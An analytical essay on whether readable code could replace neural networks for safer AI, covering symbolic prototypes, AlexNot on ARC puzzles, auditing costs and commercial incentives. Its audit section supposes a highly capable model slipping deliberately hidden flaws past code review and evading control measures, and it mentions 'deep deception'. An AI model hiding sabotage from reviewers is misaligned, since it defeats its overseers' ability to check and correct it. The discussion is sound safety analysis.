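Networks may already organise information in a fairly code-like way, which is one reason for optimism. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (Smolensky, 2026) replaces the process that produces a network's internal representations with an equation that builds a symbolic structure, and reports that the network's behaviour stayed largely the same. This worked for language models on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. But the equation covers only how the network represents its input, and the rest of the network still has to turn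 that representation into an answer. To replace the whole network, someone would have to write that part as code too.

### Recognising a flower

Segerie and Gédéon built a prototype to test whether small, checkable parts can be combined into a working image recogniser. They divided one class of flower into a flower head, a leaf and a stem, and the flower head into petals and a central disk. They used software to cut photographs into segments and trained tiny networks on the segments, each to recognise one part. Further networks combined the results.

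The finished, readable system was right 76% of the time on a set in which half of the images showed the flower. An ordinary network with about 1,000 parameters was right 92% of the time. The readable system made three times as many errors, and its accuracy was only about 60% as far above the 50% expected from guessing. It also had more parameters, since the published counts for just four of its networks add up to 1,970.

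The division into parts did have advantages. The researchers replaced the petal detector with one trained from a different starting point on slightly different data, and accuracy didn't drop noticeably. They could also test each part separately, which showed that the disk detector had picked out the wrong area in one photograph. Wentworth's objection to descriptive labels would predict this kind of error, since naming a part doesn't ensure that it does what the name says, but the researchers at least knew which part to repair.

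The prototype provides little evidence about plain code, because neural networks did all the recognising. It also wasn't very automatic, because language models were too unreliable at sorting the segments into petals, leaves and so on, and people had to do it by hand. When Segerie and Gédéon had Claude extend the list of parts and their relations to cover other images, the list grew in proportion to the number of images, with no sign of levelling off.

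They asked for funding on Manifund, a website where donors support research projects, to build an image recogniser that people could understand completely. Gédéon released the prototype's code and data in 2024 under the name "alexplainable". In February 2026 the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars, an online series, posted a recording of the pair's talk, *Constructability* (Segerie and Gedeon, 2026). No larger prototype seems to have followed.

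### AlexNot: solving puzzles without a network

A more recent paper, *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026), presents AlexNot, which tackles the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any neural networks. Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance. Most people can solve most of the puzzles, usually in a few minutes.

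AlexNot searches for the program that best compresses the examples. Listing every square of a 10-by-10 grid takes 100 entries, while "move the red shape two squares right" takes one line. If that line reproduces every "after" grid, it is probably the rule. AlexNot uses evolutionary search, as AlphaEvolve does, but it guides the search with pattern-matchers for basic concepts such as movement and counting rather than with a language model, and people can read every program it finds.

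AlexNot scored 13.33% on the test's public set, at $0.000035 per puzzle. ARC Prize, which runs the contest, lists the three best entries of 2025 at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, at $0.20 per puzzle. AlexNot's score would put it just ahead of third place for less than a five-thousandth of the cost, but it might do worse on the private puzzles that the contest entries had to solve, because developers can study the public ones while they build their systems.

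Language models have since scored much higher than all of these results. In November 2026, ARC Prize reported 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 for GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize normally tests commercial models on a semi-private set, which differs from the sets used for the earlier scores, but a gap of more than 80 points is much too large to come from the choice of puzzles. Astra must, however, cost far more per puzzle than AlexNot.

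Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI. They also combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and the pair scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. NVARC alone scored 24.0%, but that was on the private set, and the leaderboard of a contest in progress normally uses other puzzles, so the true gain could be larger or smaller than 7.5 points.

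A longer-term proposal, so far only a design, is for language models to turn their own skills into code. A coding agent would work with AlexNot and DreamCoder, an earlier system that collects useful pieces of its solutions into a library of functions. Over time, the agent would become a neurosymbolic hybrid, with code handling more of its tasks.

Mehrotra (2026), in *A Self-Improving Agent that Grows its Own DSL*, tested something similar on a small scale. A language model answers questions about tables of transactions by writing expressions in a small programming language. When the language lacks an operation that the model needs, the model writes one. With no correct answers to check against, the software adds the operation only if a second, independent implementation gives the same results and those results satisfy a conservation law, such as subtotals adding up to the total. In two other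 fields, the number of questions the system could answer grew more than tenfold for business ledgers and nearly twentyfold for visits to doctors.

The check rejected all 138 faulty operations in a test. By the same calculation as for the refund program's 3,000 emails, it should miss no more than about 2% of faults like those. But the check only works for questions with exact answers. It couldn't assess a letter of condolence, for example, because no conservation law applies to the letter and two good letters can differ.

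### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that methods that exploit growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, repeatedly outperform methods built on human knowledge. Researchers who built their knowledge of chess, speech or vision into programs made progress at first, but simpler methods that used more computing power later did better. An AI written as readable code looks like another method built on human knowledge, which suggests that it would be outperformed too.

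Segerie and Gédéon reply that Sutton's lesson is to rely on computing power and search, not on deep learning in particular, and that they would use a great deal of both. This defends their method well, because a search for programs can make use of more computing power, as Google's AlphaEvolve does. But it is a poor defence of their prototype, whose list of petals, disks, leaves and stems is the sort of human knowledge that Sutton argued against building into AI systems. Requiring readable code also limits what the search can find. If nobody could follow the best program for a task, more computing power won't produce a readable program that performs as well.

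The history of ARC's puzzles mostly supports Sutton. In October 2024 ARC Prize wrote that AI was still missing something, "maybe as fundamental as deep learning itself", and argued for combining deep learning with a search for programs. Two years later a general-purpose language model had nearly solved the harder second version of the test.

However, that line of models may work in a partly symbolic way. ARC-AGI-3, the third version, uses small interactive games with unexplained rules. *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that GPT-6 Astra kept compact symbolic notes on each game, such as the lengths of its mechanisms and which control does what. Marcus feels vindicated, and the notes do suggest that symbols are useful for such tasks. But a trained network came up with the notes and has to read them to pick the next move, so they don't show that the system could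 work without the network.

### Could anyone audit it?

Segerie and Gédéon estimate how large a very capable program might be. Someone who learned one new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code per concept, that makes 100 million lines, which they say is about the size of macOS.

That is ten times as long as the imagined program for a chief executive's job. One person would need almost 300 years to read it, but a large company could split the reading among 300 people and finish within a year, which is expensive but possible. Understanding the code is harder, because parts that look right on their own can go wrong together, as the painkiller rules did. A program with 1,000 modules has 499,500 pairs that might interact.

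Weng argues that the difficulty of maintaining code depends on how many connected rules, states and tests a change has to take into account at once, and that 500 well-separated lines can be easier to maintain than 80 lines that all affect each other. Good design can reduce that number, but models don't always write well-separated code. In one run, Voyager's library came to contain both a sensible function called mineCoalOre and one called mineFiveCoalOresV2. Willison (2026) describes a talk by Geoffrey Litt about the "cognitive debt" that programmers build up when agents make larger and larger changes and people lose track of how the code works.

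Segerie and Gédéon would have language models review each change, run the system in simulation, and test the code as heavily as SQLite, a very reliable database that they say has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. At that rate, 100 million lines of code would need 59 billion lines of tests. Computers can run that many, but only models could write them, and people would have to trust that the models had tested the right things. The plan therefore needs scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise work too large or difficult to check directly. Nobody has yet shown that it works for code on this scale.

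They also assume that "deep deception" can be set aside. The term usually refers to a system that deceives people even though none of its parts looks deceptive. The only way they know to rule this out for a general superhuman system is formal proof inside an enormous simulation, as in guaranteed safe AI. They chose readable code instead because it is far easier to produce than proofs. They think people overestimate the risk but call their assumption a working hypothesis.

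The plan's main safeguard is code review, and it is a large assumption that reviewers would catch deliberately hidden flaws. Programmers have competed in events such as the Underhanded C Contest to write harmful code that looks innocent. A model more skilled than any of them might do the same across thousands of files, with each pull request looking reasonable by itself. The laboratory's AI control measures are supposed to deal with such a model, but they would have to catch it before the code left the laboratory.

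Generality creates another problem that better reviewers wouldn't solve. The refund program is easy to audit partly because it can do only three things. A general assistant has to take instructions that nobody anticipated, and often the natural way to carry them out is to write and run new code. A Python interpreter is also a fixed program, but engineers could check every line of it and still not know what it will do tomorrow, because that depends on the code people give it. AlexNot already works a little like this, since its own code is fixed but it writes a new program for every puzzle. People can read that program, but they would normally do so after it has produced the answer.

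A collection of narrow services avoids this problem as long as each service has a limited set of actions and people decide how to combine the services. A service that combines the others to handle any request a user types in has the same problem.

### Would developers switch?

Companies already adopt fixed programs when they are cheaper or better. Google put AlphaEvolve's formula into its data centres, and Microsoft removed the model from many of its incident investigations to cut costs. Nobody had to persuade either company to give up capability for safety, but developers of general-purpose AI would be giving up the abilities that customers pay for. Stockfish's developers, who had far less money at stake, removed their readable evaluation function once it no longer helped the program win.

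The LessWrong discussion *Why are neuro-symbolic systems not considered when it comes to AI Safety?* covers the incentives. One participant said that existing AI approaches received 77% of all venture funding, with 26% going to OpenAI alone, and asked who could change course. Another answered that a new company with a clearly safe design would have no trouble raising money or hiring. The first agreed, but doubted that such a company could reach general AI before the established ones. They thought it would do better to show quickly that its method worked and caused only a modest delay, then get a leading developer to adopt it, perhaps by selling itself to one.

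The second participant also gave a simpler reason for the lack of interest: nobody knows of a neurosymbolic design that is meaningfully safer than deep learning. This claim is too harsh on narrow programs, which at least can't follow instructions hidden in an email. It seems fair for general-purpose systems, because there is no readable general-purpose system to compare with deep learning.

Case and Danger want their approach to fit companies' commercial incentives, and a model that turned its routine skills into code would be cheaper to run. But a company that cares only about cost will convert the easy, repetitive skills and keep the network for everything else. The network would still handle unfamiliar requests, where people most want to know what the system will do.

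Segerie and Gédéon rely on governments instead. Their plan requires a multinational agreement to keep all powerful models inside laboratories. They admit that such an agreement seems very unstable, but consider it necessary whether or not anyone adopts their method. With an agreement that strong, though, much of the safety would come from confining the models, and readable code would mainly be a way to get useful products out of them.

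### Readable and still dangerous

Even a perfect audit shows only what a program does, not how people will use it. Suppose a company writes a plain program that finds security flaws in other software as well as the best models can. Reviewers could understand every line and confirm that it has no hidden aims, but its owner could still use it to find a way into a hospital's server. Segerie and Gédéon say that releasing a powerful autonomous agent could end with people being replaced, whether the agent is "white box or black box, or any color really".

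Developers would remove dangerous skills, such as a function for fighting people, before release. This protects users of the official version, but if the source code leaks, anyone who can read it can write the function back in or delete the check that blocks it. Language models have a similar problem, because people with a copy of a model's parameters can often train its safeguards away. Safeguards in readable code are even easier to remove, because an attacker can see exactly what to change.

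A leaked program might also be much cheaper to run. A large language model needs expensive hardware, which limits how many people can misuse a stolen one and how widely. AlexNot runs on ordinary processors, and $1,000 pays for more than 28 million puzzles. Case and Danger welcome this, because AI that runs on hardware people already own makes it harder for a few companies to control the technology. That benefit has few drawbacks when the program solves grid puzzles, but a program that finds security flaws would be just as cheap for criminals to run.
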